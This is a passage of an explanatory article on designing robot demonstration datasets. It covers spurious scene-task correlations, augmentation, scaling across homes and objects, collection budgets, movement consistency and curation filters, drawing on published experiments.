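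### Variety that makes the problem worse

Adding variety can also create new false links. In another LIBERO test, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each of the ten tasks its own, and MiniVLA's success on new pairings dropped to zero. This happened because each viewpoint now identified a single task, whereas each of the two original viewpoints had covered five. On the measure above, the link rose from 0.46 to 1.

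A company that films each chore in a different home also creates a false link between the home and the chore. Its dataset may look varied because it includes ten kitchens, but each kitchen appears with only one chore, so a robot can learn to choose the chore by recognizing the kitchen. The Hugging Face team had little risk of this when it varied its backgrounds, because every session recorded the same task.

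### Scenery that never changes

Irrelevant objects can do harm even if they never vary. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated ALOHA, a two-armed robot, picking up a red cube with one arm and passing it to the other. The red cube started anywhere in a 20-centimetre square, while six irrelevant cubes always lay in the same places. An ACT policy succeeded 89% of the time with the six cubes present and 23% of the time without them.

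Chen and colleagues call this causal confusion, meaning that a policy mistakes something that merely accompanied the correct action for a reason to take it. Normalised mutual information would not detect the problem, because the position of a cube that never moves has zero entropy and so shares no information with any other variable. The policy may have used the six cubes as landmarks for judging where the red one was. Similarly, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* that policies often inferred the camera's position from a fixed background, which stopped working when the camera or the workspace moved. But the policy in the cube experiment may have failed because images without the cubes were unfamiliar, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The same uncertainty applies to the bread robot's failures on new tablecloths.

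The robot's first movements were mostly right. With the six cubes gone, it still touched the red cube in 87% of attempts, but lifted the cube in only 54% and passed it on in 23%. A misleading scene can therefore also cause small errors that compound later.

Varying the number of cubes in the demonstrations helped far more than varying their colours and positions, because the test changed how many cubes were present. When every demonstration had six cubes, in changing colours and positions, success in the empty scene was 34%. When the number ranged from one to six, with each number equally likely, success rose to 91%.

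Chen and colleagues also tried a training method that needs no new demonstrations. It switches off random parts of the image features during training, then runs the trained policy many times to find which parts the policy does best without. This reached 82% in the empty scene. The repeated runs are easy in a simulator but slow on a physical robot.

### Finding the links and recording bridges

A team can start looking for false links before training by listing the factors that can differ between recordings: the task, the object's type, colour and position, the background, lighting, table height and camera position. The list should also include factors a camera doesn't show directly, such as the wording of instructions and the habits of individual demonstrators, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) mention in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting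 Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. Even a single word can become a shortcut. In a test reported in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the word "red" triggered a learned movement in one VLA regardless of where the red object was.

The next step is to count how often each pair of factors occurs together. Suppose a robot has to fetch three objects, and a team has recorded these demonstrations at two counters:

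| Instruction | Counter A | Counter B |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the mug | 60 | 0 |
| Fetch the bowl | 0 | 60 |
| Fetch the jar | 60 | 60 |

Without the jar, the counter and the instruction determine each other, so the link is 1. Adding the jar reduces it to 0.4. If the team also recorded the mug at counter B and the bowl at counter A, 60 times each, the link would be 0. Recording the missing combinations is the most direct remedy. A shared object like the jar is useful when that isn't possible, for example because the recording site has closed. All three objects should be on the counter in every recording. If the jar appears only when the instruction names it, the robot can again identify the task from the image alone.

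A column whose entries are all the same also deserves attention, because a factor that never changed can cause the same kind of failure as the six cubes did.

When many factors vary, nobody can record every combination. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) taught a robot arm to put a fork in a container while varying the fork, its position, the container, the table height and the table surface. Each factor had four values, giving 1,024 combinations, and the team recorded 16 of them, ten times each. The best method, called Stair, changes one factor at a time and keeps each change when it moves on to the next.

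In two kitchens where the team had recorded no demonstrations, the Stair policy succeeded in 31 of 40 trials. A policy whose data changed one factor at a time but always returned to the starting set-up succeeded in 24, and one trained on 160 demonstrations of a single set-up succeeded in 1. All three policies also trained on BridgeData V2, a large earlier collection of robot demonstrations. Without it, the Stair policy failed every trial, so the Stair demonstrations did not replace broad earlier data.

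Gao and colleagues also tested a method that changes every factor at once, so that each value of one factor always occurs with the same value of another. In simulations that varied two factors, this method did nearly as well as Stair, even though it is the worst possible design by Xing and colleagues' measure. With five factors, only Stair clearly beat random choice. A perfect link in the data makes a shortcut possible, but whether a policy uses it also depends on the task and the model.

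Policies learn some false links more readily than others. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six policies on data that deliberately paired two features, such as colour and type of object. They then asked for something that wasn't there, such as a blue cup when the table held a blue star and a red cup. When π0.5 went for one of the two objects, it chose the one with the right colour about 79% of the time. Colour ranked first or joint first in all six policies, while size and the verb (push or lift, for example) usually ranked near the bottom.

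The team used this ranking to decide which combinations to record, with more demonstrations for the features that policies tend to overlook. In a physical task with steamed buns, a policy trained on 100 demonstrations chosen this way succeeded in 26 of 48 trials, compared with 18 for 100 demonstrations of random combinations and 23 for 200 random ones. Spreading 100 demonstrations across all 16 combinations did worse than the selected set, probably because each combination got only about six. A team that can record only a few demonstrations may therefore do better to leave some cells of the table empty, as long as the filled ones connect.

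### What edited images can and cannot replace

Image augmentation, training on altered copies of recorded images, can fill some of the remaining gaps without new recordings. One kind redraws a scene from another camera angle. Xing and colleagues also swapped objects between scenes. In their recordings, a banana always appeared from the left on a yellow tablecloth and a watermelon always from the right on a bare table. Software cut each fruit out of the image, filled in the background and pasted the other fruit in the same spot. It then put the original fruit back elsewhere in the scene as a distraction. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the physical robot, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in a simulator. The team measured which fruit the robot went for and did not report how often it completed the task.

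Changing the training method can add to the benefit of altered images. Kim and colleagues trained two policies on the same altered images, one with ordinary behaviour cloning and one that also learned to predict a summary of the next few images, designed to leave out viewpoint and background. Both succeeded about 82% of the time in familiar simulated scenes. When the researchers changed the camera, lighting or background, or added noise to the image, average success fell to 38.2% with ordinary behaviour cloning and 69.1% with the added prediction task.

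Gerigk and colleagues instead trained a small extra network to predict the task from the image features, and adjusted those features to make its predictions wrong. This makes the scene less reliable for identifying the task during training, so the policy learns to depend more on the instruction. They tested the method on a physical ALOHA robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right. In the training data, the left task always had a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, and the right task always had a green cup and no towel. One version of SmolVLA succeeded in every trial with these pairings and in none with the pairings swapped. With the new method, it succeeded in every swapped trial too.

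In simulation, the method lowered π0.5's success on familiar pairings from 66% to 45%, and one of three training runs produced a model that still used the shortcut about 90% of the time. The tests covered only two tasks at a time. The team also tuned the strength of the effect using results on swapped pairings, and a company would need to run extra trials to get those results.

Removing a cue can also remove something the robot needs. A placemat might be irrelevant when the robot is picking up a cup, but it shows where the plate goes when the robot is setting a table. Recolouring objects at random is a good way to break a link between colour and task, unless the instruction identifies an object by its colour, as in "pick up the red mug".

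The main limit of augmentation is that it changes the picture but not the recorded movement. Software can paste a glass bottle over a cardboard box, but the fingers still close to the width of the box with the force that suited it. It can redraw the table ten centimetres higher, but the arm still follows the old path and would hit the table. Training a robot to handle a new weight, a slippery surface or a drawer that sticks requires new recordings or a simulator that models the contact accurately.

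A similar problem arises when the gripper changes. In *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) studied how recordings from one robot can help another. Broad, unmatched demonstrations worked well for new camera angles and backgrounds but helped much less when the gripper or arm changed. For those changes, the most useful data were pairs of demonstrations in which two robots did the same task with the same objects in the same layout. These pairs are also bridges, since only the robot differs between them.

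Physical factors also combine less reliably than visual ones, so recording time is better spent on them. When Gao and colleagues combined new forks with new table surfaces, the robot succeeded in 8 of 9 trials. When they combined new fork positions with new table heights, each of which the robot had practised separately, it succeeded in 2 of 9.

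## Dividing a collection budget among places, objects and repetitions

Suppose a company can afford 1,600 demonstrations of a robot pouring a drink. It could record all of them in one room, or 50 in each of 32 places, with a different bottle and mug in each place. The evidence strongly favours the second plan if the robot will work in customers' homes, though the first is reasonable if the robot will only work in that one room.

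Most of that evidence comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on a physical robot. The team recorded the demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which a person can carry from place to place without a robot. They trained a separate policy for each of four tasks: pouring from a bottle into a mug (with the bottle's cap on), putting a computer mouse on its pad, folding a towel and unplugging a charger.

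The four policies were trained on data from 32 places, with a different object in each and 50 to 57 demonstrations per place. In eight new places with new objects, they succeeded in 85%, 92.5%, 87.5% and 90% of trials. Four people recorded the data for the last two tasks in one afternoon. Towel folding worked every time in five of the new places but only 60% of the time in two others, though with five trials per place, that difference could be due to chance.

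Lin and colleagues recorded more than 3,700 pouring demonstrations in one room with 32 sets of objects, but they tested those policies only in the same room, so estimating how they would do in new places takes some inference. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by how well the robot did each step. A policy trained on about 114 pouring demonstrations in one place, with one bottle and mug, scored 0.05 in new places. In a separate round of tests, a policy trained on about 430 demonstrations in one place with four sets of objects scored 0.36. More recordings in that room would probably have added little, because even with eight places the scores stopped rising at about 400 demonstrations.

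*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) compares two policies trained on 400 demonstrations each, though it varied the layout on a table and not the room. The first policy's demonstrations all used one layout, while the second's were spread over four layouts that needed different reaches. With objects in positions that neither policy had trained on, the first succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the second in 30 of 40. In familiar layouts, the first succeeded in 40 of 40 and the second in 37 of 40, so testing only those layouts would have favored the policy that did much worse in new ones.

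### What the next ten homes add

Lin and colleagues found that scores improved roughly as a power law. Let $x$ be the number of training places, each with its own object, and let $y$ be the gap between the policy's score and a perfect 1. For pouring, the fitted curve is

$$y=1.068\,x^{-0.579}$$

Doubling the number of places multiplies the gap by $2^{-0.579}$, or about 0.67, whether the company goes from 5 places to 10 or from 50 to 100. Adding ten homes therefore helps much more early on than later. Going from 10 homes to 20 should reduce the gap from 0.28 to 0.19, while going from 100 to 110 should reduce it only from 0.074 to 0.070.

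Such a curve implies that high reliability requires many places. For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues calculate that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, each with its own object. The pouring curve gives about 3,200 for the same score. Neither estimate deserves much trust, because the researchers used no more than 32 such pairs, and each curve rests on six points of 40 trials each. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that so few trials leave the exponent of such a curve loosely determined.

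The curve also assumes that the gap can shrink to zero, which it can't if some customers own bottles too wide for the gripper. The fit is useful for deciding whether to collect data in 20 homes or 40, but not for promising a customer 99% success.

Policies handled new objects better than new places. Policies trained on eight objects scored about 0.8 on unfamiliar objects in the training room. Policies trained in eight places scored 0.69 for pouring and 0.60 for the mouse task when tested in unfamiliar places with a familiar object. Recording several objects in each place helped only when there were few places. In one place, using four sets of pouring objects instead of one raised the score from 0.14 to 0.36, but with 16 places it made almost no difference (0.74 and 0.73).

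Lin and colleagues therefore recommend visiting as many places as possible and using one new object in each. That suits a robot with a single task. If the robot has several, the team should record more than one task in each place, so that the robot doesn't learn to choose its task by the room it is in.

### How many repetitions each place needs

The project's raw scores also allow comparisons in which the total number of demonstrations stays about the same and only the number of places changes. These are the pouring scores in new places with new objects:

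| Total demonstrations | 4 places | 8 places | 16 places | 32 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 230 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| about 460 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| about 910 | – | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| about 1,820 | – | – | 0.76 | 0.92 |

With 16 places, the score was the same whether each place had about 28, 57 or 114 demonstrations. With 1,820 demonstrations in total, the score was much higher for 32 places than for 16.

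In the first row, however, spreading 230 demonstrations over 32 places leaves only seven for each, and the policy did no better than with four places. Small differences in this table could be due to chance, but the mouse task also scored lower with 32 places (0.70) than with 16 (0.82) at about the same total number of demonstrations. A team with a very small budget should therefore choose fewer places and record at least 15 to 30 demonstrations in each. For larger budgets, Lin and colleagues recommend 50 per place for tasks about as hard as theirs.

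For those 50 demonstrations, the collectors put the objects in random positions and changed the height and angle of the gripper before each recording. They report that without this variation, the policy worked only from certain starting positions. The bread robot also learned from 50 demonstrations, but the roll was always in the same spot.

Tasks with tight tolerances can need far more repetition. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, studied jobs such as fitting a peg into a hole, using a simulated arm. With 10 millimetres of clearance, their fitted curve implies that doubling the demonstrations cuts the failure rate by about 39%. With 4 millimetres, it cuts the rate by only 12%. They describe the number of demonstrations $N$ needed for a given success rate by

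$$\log N=\frac{m}{P-c}+n$$

where $P$ is the tolerance, $m$ and $n$ are fitted constants, and $c$ is the finest tolerance the whole system can reach. As $P$ approaches $c$, the cost in demonstrations grows without limit. For the peg, $c$ was 2.35 millimetres. A camera on the wrist or a better demonstrator lowers $c$, so a team working near the limit may gain more from new equipment than from another thousand recordings.

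More places also help only if the network can learn from them. Lin and colleagues trained several networks on the same pouring data from 32 places. The policy scored 0.90 with a large pretrained image encoder, 0.66 with a smaller pretrained one, and 0.03 with the large encoder trained from scratch. A team that sees no benefit from new places should check its image encoder before going back to recording in one room.

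The recommendation of 50 demonstrations per place comes from four short tabletop tasks, one type of policy and data from hand-held grippers, which record movements with small errors. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) extends part of the result to two more tasks, throwing away rubbish and fetching drinks. In these tasks too, policies trained on more objects needed fewer demonstrations of each, and each added object helped less than the one before.

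### A test with longer household tasks

Physical Intelligence tested how the number of training locations affects a mobile robot doing chores that can take several minutes. In *π0.5* (2025), the company trained versions of its π0.5 model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. Every version was trained on the same number of distinct samples, so versions with more locations had less data from each location.

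The robot put dishes in a sink, packed items into a drawer, put away laundry and made a bed in mock homes that were not in its training data. Performance generally rose with the number of training locations. With 104 locations, the model performed about as well as a control model whose training data included the test homes. In this experiment, data from about a hundred other homes could therefore replace data from the customer's own home.

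However, every version also learned from other robots and from material on the web. When the company left out this data, a model trained on the 104 locations and one trained in the test homes both performed much worse. A company that starts with no data can't expect 104 homes to be enough.

The company also asked the robot to pick up named objects from a kitchen counter. Training in more locations helped here too, because each home added new household items. The robot improved faster on new examples of familiar kinds of object than on kinds missing from the training data.

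### Simulated rooms and a prosthetic hand

A new room costs almost nothing in a simulator. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping*, Shi, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to train a policy for a prosthetic hand. The wearer moves the arm towards an object, and the policy uses images from a wrist camera to control when and how the fingers close. Success in unfamiliar rooms rose from 44.2% to 57.4% when the number of training rooms increased from two to eight. Success on unfamiliar objects rose from 26.8% to 42.2% as the number of training objects increased from 10 to 100, with no gain after 75.

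Each extra room added 200 grasps and each extra object added 10, so some of the gain in these figures may come from having more data rather than more variety.

Shi and colleagues then had 12 people wear a real hand in three scenes with different tables and walls. An earlier model, trained only on real grasps at white tables, succeeded in 98% and 99% of trials in the first two scenes and in none in the third. In the third scene, it could not keep the fingers open while the wearer held the hand still before reaching. Testing in only the first two scenes would have missed this failure. The model trained in simulated rooms succeeded in 90%, 92% and 95% of trials in the three scenes. Variety may not explain the whole difference, because one model learned from real data and the other from simulated data.

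Two other simulation projects kept the number of demonstrations fixed and got different results. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) spread 1,000 demonstrations of stacking cups over 10 to 1,000 simulated worlds, and success in 100 unfamiliar scenes rose steadily with the number of worlds. *MolmoB0T* (2026) used 50,000 demonstrations and found that adding environments had little effect.

*MolmoB0T* suggests that variety in shapes and movements mattered more than variety in appearance, and that its image encoder's earlier training may already have covered much of the variety in appearance. Each of its environments also had several rooms, so even its smallest set was varied. In the cup-stacking project, by contrast, new worlds brought new object shapes and layouts as well as new backgrounds. Both results would make sense if a new room helps mainly when it changes what the robot has to do, or when the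 policy has seen very few rooms. Recording in another home may add little if the table is identical and only the wallpaper differs.

### What a new place costs

Recording with a real robot in many places is slow. For *DROID* (2024), a dataset of robot demonstrations, 50 people at several research institutions began every session by moving a robot to a new scene and positioning its cameras. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the work took 12 months and produced 350 hours of data from 564 scenes. On average, that is about 37 minutes of data per scene and seven hours per collector over the year. The cost per scene can't be calculated from these figures because they don't include how long each person worked.

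A simple formula helps with planning. If setting up in a new place takes time $s$, each demonstration takes time $r$, and the team records $k$ demonstrations per place, then a total working time $B$ pays for

$$M=\frac{B}{s+kr}$$

places. Suppose a team has 40 hours and each demonstration takes half a minute. If a hand-held gripper takes 10 minutes to set up, the team can record 50 demonstrations in each of 68 places. If moving a robot takes two hours, it can do the same in only 16.

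By the same formula, cutting repetitions adds many places only when moving the equipment is quick. Going from 50 demonstrations per place to 25 raises the number of places from 68 to 106 with the hand-held gripper, but only from 16 to 18 with the robot. A team that has spent two hours moving a robot should stay and record more, preferably with other objects and at other table heights. Video of people at work is a cheaper source of variety (*HubEgo-100K* covers more than 15,000 environments), although it contains no robot actions.

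### Choosing what to vary from a site survey

The homes or workplaces a team records in should resemble the ones where the robot will work. Before recording, the team can visit a sample of those sites or ask for photographs and measurements. It should note the range of table heights, surfaces, lighting, clutter, and object sizes and weights, along with anything that is physically hard to move. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.5 had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard to open.

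A survey can also save work. If every counter in a chain of shops is 90 centimetres high, demonstrations at other heights waste time. If a fifth of the homes have round door knobs and the gripper can't turn them, the company needs to change the gripper or promise customers less.

One kind of variety doesn't reliably substitute for another. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a pretrained policy further on increasing numbers of scenes with the same object. With the better of two training methods, success in unfamiliar scenes rose by 36.5 percentage points. On unfamiliar objects, both methods initially made the policy worse, and it recovered with only one of them as scenes were added. Training on different objects, with one scene for each, improved results on unfamiliar objects only once there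 were eight objects.

The survey shows which factors differ between sites, but not which ones the policy finds difficult. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, offer a way to find out from a small pilot dataset. The team first records some demonstrations that vary each factor. It then removes the demonstrations for one factor, say lighting, and adds them back in steps, training and testing a policy at each step. A curve fitted to the results predicts success after $n$ lighting demonstrations:

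$$\hat\Phi(n)=1-a\,(n+d)^{b},\qquad a>0,\ b<0$$

Here $d$ is the number of demonstrations in the rest of the dataset, and $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. After repeating this for every factor, the team spends its remaining budget on the factor whose curve predicts the largest gain. If all the curves look alike, it divides the budget among the factors.

In five simulated tasks, policies given 100 extra demonstrations chosen this way succeeded 66.9% of the time on average. Dividing the 100 equally among the factors gave 55.4%. Collecting all 100 for the factor with the lowest success rate gave 58.5%, because the factor that causes the most failures is not always the one where more data helps most.

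Zha and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on three tasks with a physical arm and found that most of the extra budget should go to visual factors. For putting a mouse in a drawer, it was best spent on varying table surfaces and lighting. Varying the positions of the objects or the robot further helped little, because the pilot data already covered positions well. This goes against the usual advice to spend recording time on physical factors, and it shows why a pilot can be worth running.

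The pilot takes considerable work. Even with the factors grouped in pairs, five factors required training 12 policies, and each policy on the physical arm needed about 15 trials. Another version avoids the trials by measuring how similar the policy's internal features are for images from the training data and from the target sites. It did about as well in most tests. Predictions from either version become less accurate for large budgets, so a team with a large budget should repeat the pilot as it collects data.

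### When factors can vary separately

Once a team has chosen its factors, it must decide which combinations to record. $N$ factors with $k$ values each give $k^N$ combinations, but a team can show every value at least once by recording $1+N(k-1)$ of them. Gao's team could cover every value in its fork task this way with only 16 set-ups.

The shortcut works only if the policy can combine changes that appeared separately in its training data. Gao and colleagues tested this with 90 combinations of two changes, such as a new fork on a new surface. A policy trained on demonstrations of each change by itself succeeded in 59 of them, while a policy trained on the same number of demonstrations without any changes succeeded in 22. Both policies were also trained on an earlier collection of robot data. Without that earlier data, the first policy succeeded in only 28.

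The robot succeeded in 8 of 9 cases when a new fork type was combined with each of the other four factors. Gao and colleagues think this is because the forks were similar enough to need much the same grasp. The robot did badly when a tall, narrow cup was combined with new fork positions or new table heights, because it had to place the fork differently to get it into the cup. A reasonable rule is to vary two factors separately when the movement for the combination is close to one already in the data. When both factors change the movement, as object position and table height do, the team should record them together.

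Suppose a survey finds three common counter heights, four areas where people leave their mugs, four kinds of surface and four kinds of lighting. Recording every combination would take 192 set-ups. The team could instead record the 12 combinations of height and area, changing the surface and lighting between set-ups so that each surface appears once at each height. The policy then could not learn to judge a counter's height from its surface.

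## Deciding how alike the demonstrated movements should be

Once a team has chosen the places, objects and starting positions for its demonstrations, it has to decide how much operators' movements may vary within those set-ups. There is a strong case that two operators facing the same table should reach for the mug in the same way.

### Why two good methods can produce one bad policy

Suppose a vase stands directly between a robot's hand and a mug. Half the operators pass it 10 centimetres to the left, half pass it 10 centimetres to the right, and every demonstration succeeds. Basic behaviour cloning looks for the action with the smallest average squared error. If the policy moves the hand $a$ centimetres sideways, counting left as negative, that error is

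$$\tfrac12(a+10)^2+\tfrac12(a-10)^2=a^2+100$$

The error is smallest at $a=0$, so the policy drives the hand straight into the vase. Even if 80% of the operators go left, the best prediction is 6 centimetres to the left, which still hits the vase if the hand needs 8 centimetres of clearance. Adding more demonstrations in the same proportions doesn't change the prediction.

Averaging different movements does the most damage when the gripper is about to touch an object. The average of two slightly different reaches through open space is usually another workable reach, but the average of a grasp on a mug's handle and a grasp on its rim may miss both.

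Policies that can represent several options avoid the averaging. With the noise-removal method of *Diffusion Policy* (2023), different random starting numbers can lead the robot to pass on the left or on the right, but not in between. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) describes this as the method's main advantage over ordinary behaviour cloning.

This only partly solves the problem, because the policy still has to learn each route from half the data. It can also switch routes partway, because it generates each new chunk of movement from fresh random numbers. After the hand has moved two centimetres to the left, the next chunk may be for passing on the right. Longer chunks make this less likely, but they also make the robot slower to react when something slips.

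### Consistent actions against wide coverage

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, turned this into a general argument against collecting as many different situations as possible. They measure how far the situations a policy reaches differ from those the demonstrator reached, and prove that over $T$ steps this difference is at most

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(T-t)\,d_t$$

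Here $d_t$ is the average gap at step $t$ between the policy's choice of actions and the demonstrator's, in the situations the policy reaches. Early gaps count most because they affect more of the remaining steps. Wider coverage reduces $d_t$ by giving the policy examples for more situations. But if operators respond to those situations differently, each response is harder to learn and $d_t$ rises again.

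A simulated test separated the two effects. A scripted robot arm put a square nut on a peg while random noise varied its path. In one version, the noise pushed the arm, but the recordings kept the actions the script intended. In the other, the noise was added to the recorded actions. At matched noise levels, both versions covered similar situations. The noisy actions made the policy much worse with 50 demonstrations but only moderately worse with 200, because the errors averaged out. This noise is milder than the choice at the vase, where the average of the recorded actions is wrong no matter how many are recorded.

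Recordings by people gave a less tidy result. For the same nut task, Belkhale and colleagues compared groups of recordings by operators of different skill:

| Operators | Policy success | Variation in actions | Length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient | 58% | 0.073 | 150 |
| Better | 36% | 0.062 | 190 |
| Okay | 12% | 0.099 | 250 |
| Worse | 2% | 0.061 | 350 |

The recordings with the least measured variation produced the worst policy. Yet the researchers could see operators in that group gripping different parts of the nut. They suspect their measure missed this because it compares actions one moment at a time. The length of the recordings predicted success much better, both in this task and in a second one with a can. The proficient group also had 200 recordings while the others had 100, so skill explains only part of that group's lead.

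### Measuring the variety of whole paths

Geometric Entropy, the measure from Luo and colleagues, compares the whole paths the hand takes through free space, leaving out the grasp itself. Software reduces each path to 50 evenly spaced points, moves and rotates it so that all paths end at the same target pose, and scales it to a standard length. After this, two reaches of the same shape count as identical even if the mugs stood in different places or one operator moved faster.

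The software then finds the independent ways in which the paths differ in shape, and the variance $\lambda_j$ along each. With $p_j=\lambda_j/\sum_k\lambda_k$, the measure is

$$H_G=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j+\ln\sum_j\lambda_j$$

The first term grows when the variety is spread over many kinds of difference, and the second grows when the paths lie further apart.

To control how much movements varied in a simulator, Luo and colleagues made the hand pass through a point on a circle above the target before descending. A larger circle gave wider detours. They either let the point fall anywhere on the circle or fixed it on one side. For stacking cubes, near-straight descents scored 2.90. Detours in all directions on the largest circle scored 3.67, while equally wide detours that always went the same way scored 3.00. Wide detours can therefore be nearly as consistent as near-straight descents if they all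 go the same way.

Diffusion policies can represent several options, but those trained on these paths still did best at a middle level of variety. That best level of variety fell as the number of demonstrations rose from 100 to 1,000. When the team fine-tuned π0.5 on the simulated cube task, success fell almost steadily as variety increased.

The physical tests used an ARX arm and ACT policies. Three people recorded demonstrations at five levels of variety, 100 per level. The team tested each setting in 40 trials and repeated the work with three random seeds. Success at stacking cubes rose and then fell, with a peak near 3.3. Success at putting a toy panda in a basket and opening a drawer fell as variety increased. Five levels show only roughly where a peak lies, and with 40 trials, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about eight percentage points.

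Luo and colleagues explain the pattern by what they call task mastery. A policy that struggles benefits from seeing more ways to approach the cube, while one that already succeeds gains little and may mix up the different approaches. They suggest estimating mastery from the success rate after training on uniform demonstrations, which makes the idea usable in advance. They report no tests in new places or with new objects, so the curves measure reliability only in familiar conditions.

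### Differences in speed

Operators who follow the same path at different speeds can give a policy conflicting examples. If one moves twice as fast as another, the next 100 recorded movements take the faster operator's hand all the way to the mug and the slower operator's hand only halfway. The policy is then trained to predict two different chunks from the same starting image.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, removed much of this conflict after the demonstrations had been recorded. They trained a small network to predict the usual speed from the camera images. For each training example, they then took a longer or shorter stretch of the recording, so that the amount of movement matched the prediction, and resampled it to the standard number of steps. A single speed would not have worked for everything, because inserting a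 plug needs a slow phase and pouring needs a pause.

They tested the method on a VLA called GO-1 with four physical tasks, including pouring water and folding shorts. They ran each task in familiar scenes, with new objects and surroundings, and with visual distractions. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same gain as from using 2.5 times as much pretraining data. In a separate comparison on wiping a table and making a sandwich, 60 adjusted demonstrations worked better than 120 unadjusted ones.

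Shi and colleagues argue that differences in path represent useful strategies and should stay in the data. Their experiments removed only differences in speed, so they did not test whether keeping varied paths helped. The method needs a controller that can follow the altered speeds accurately, and it doesn't suit tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

### Two experiments that point in opposite directions

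Two papers from October 2026 changed the variety of movement in opposite directions, and both reported large gains.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DISCODEMO*, made the demonstrations more varied. They trained a program by trial and error in a simulator, rewarding it for completing the task and, when it succeeded, for doing so in different ways. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on 3,000 of the program's successful runs for each of four tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, stacking cubes and inserting two kinds of peg. The resulting policies succeeded 62% of the time in simulation. The best-performing alternative, trained on data from the same program without the reward for variety, succeeded 40% of the time. On a physical arm, policies trained on the varied data succeeded in 62 of 80 trials, compared with 31 for those trained on the uniform data.

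In *ONEDEMO*, Qian, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the demonstrated movements more alike. Their software starts from one demonstration and learns when to begin each part of the movement and how to shift or turn that part for new object positions. They used it to generate 1,000 demonstrations for each of nine simulated two-handed tasks. Policies trained on these demonstrations succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the same kind of network trained on an existing dataset, DexMimicGen. The two datasets covered almost the same range of object positions, but in all nine tasks the hands moved more consistently relative to the objects in the new dataset.

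A diffusion policy, which can represent several options, reached 82.7% when trained on the DexMimicGen data, closing only about a quarter of the gap. Qian and colleagues offer consistency as a hypothesis, because the datasets came from different software and may differ in other ways. They also report each policy's best result from repeated checks during training, which inflates the figures.

The papers' results may conflict because their datasets started with different amounts of variety. Without the reward for variety, the program in *DISCODEMO* repeated nearly the same solution, so adding alternatives could help. The DexMimicGen data may already have had more variety than the policies trained on it could use. Nobody has measured both datasets on the same scale to check this. Park and colleagues found that too much variety reduced success, and that the best amount differed between tasks.

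Park's result is harder to reconcile with the steady decline Luo found for π0.5. Both teams fine-tuned that model to stack cubes, yet in Park's simulation varied solutions raised success from 29% to 57%. A 29% baseline counts as low mastery by Luo's own test, so variety should help there. Broad pretraining alone is therefore a poor guide to whether variety will help, and a team should measure how well its model does on uniform data.

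Part of Park's gain may come from coverage that would help any policy that drifts. Corrective demonstrations substantially improved the policies trained on uniform data, though policies trained on varied data still did better when given the same corrections. Across seven ways of generating data, success also correlated somewhat more closely with the variety of the whole dataset than with the variety of solutions to one fixed scene, but seven data points are too few to draw much from that difference.

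### Filtering the recordings afterwards

A team can also try to make its data more consistent by deleting recordings that look wrong. Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, tested filters for doing this on a simulated task of moving a bowl to a plate. Of 80 recordings, 16 were sound. In the other 64, the gripper opened during the lift and dropped the bowl. Each filter ranked all 80 recordings and kept the top 60.

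The filter that was best at detecting the fault produced one of the worst policies. It scored recordings by when the gripper opened, and it ranked a good recording above a faulty one about 80% of the time. The resulting policy succeeded in 13.3% of trials, against 3.3% with no filtering. Another filter compared each recording's overall motion with that of the average good recording. It ranked such pairs correctly only 64% of the time, but its policy succeeded in 90% of trials.

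Every filter kept at least 44 faulty recordings, so the results depended heavily on which ones remained. Bedi thinks the gripper filter kept faulty recordings in which the drop came slightly later and discarded some good ones. The set-up is extreme, since Bedi estimates that 20 to 40% of recordings are typically faulty. Each result is also an average of only three training runs.

Results also varied between runs. In Bedi (2026), *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, one filter led to success rates of 90, 3, 0, 97 and 100% in five runs that differed only in their random seed. The average was 58%, compared with 64% on the same task without filtering. Scoring each phase of the movement separately was not the best strategy on any of three tasks. The paper recommends applying one measure that tracks the fault, but this is hard to reconcile with the failure of the gripper filter in the earlier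 experiment.

Several filters at first seemed nearly perfect at finding faults because the faulty recordings ran longer. When Bedi cut all recordings to the same length, most of that apparent accuracy disappeared. A filter that favors short recordings would also tend to delete recoveries, even though length predicted success well in Belkhale's data. According to *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026), filters that use only the actions miss the kinds of fault that damage policies most.

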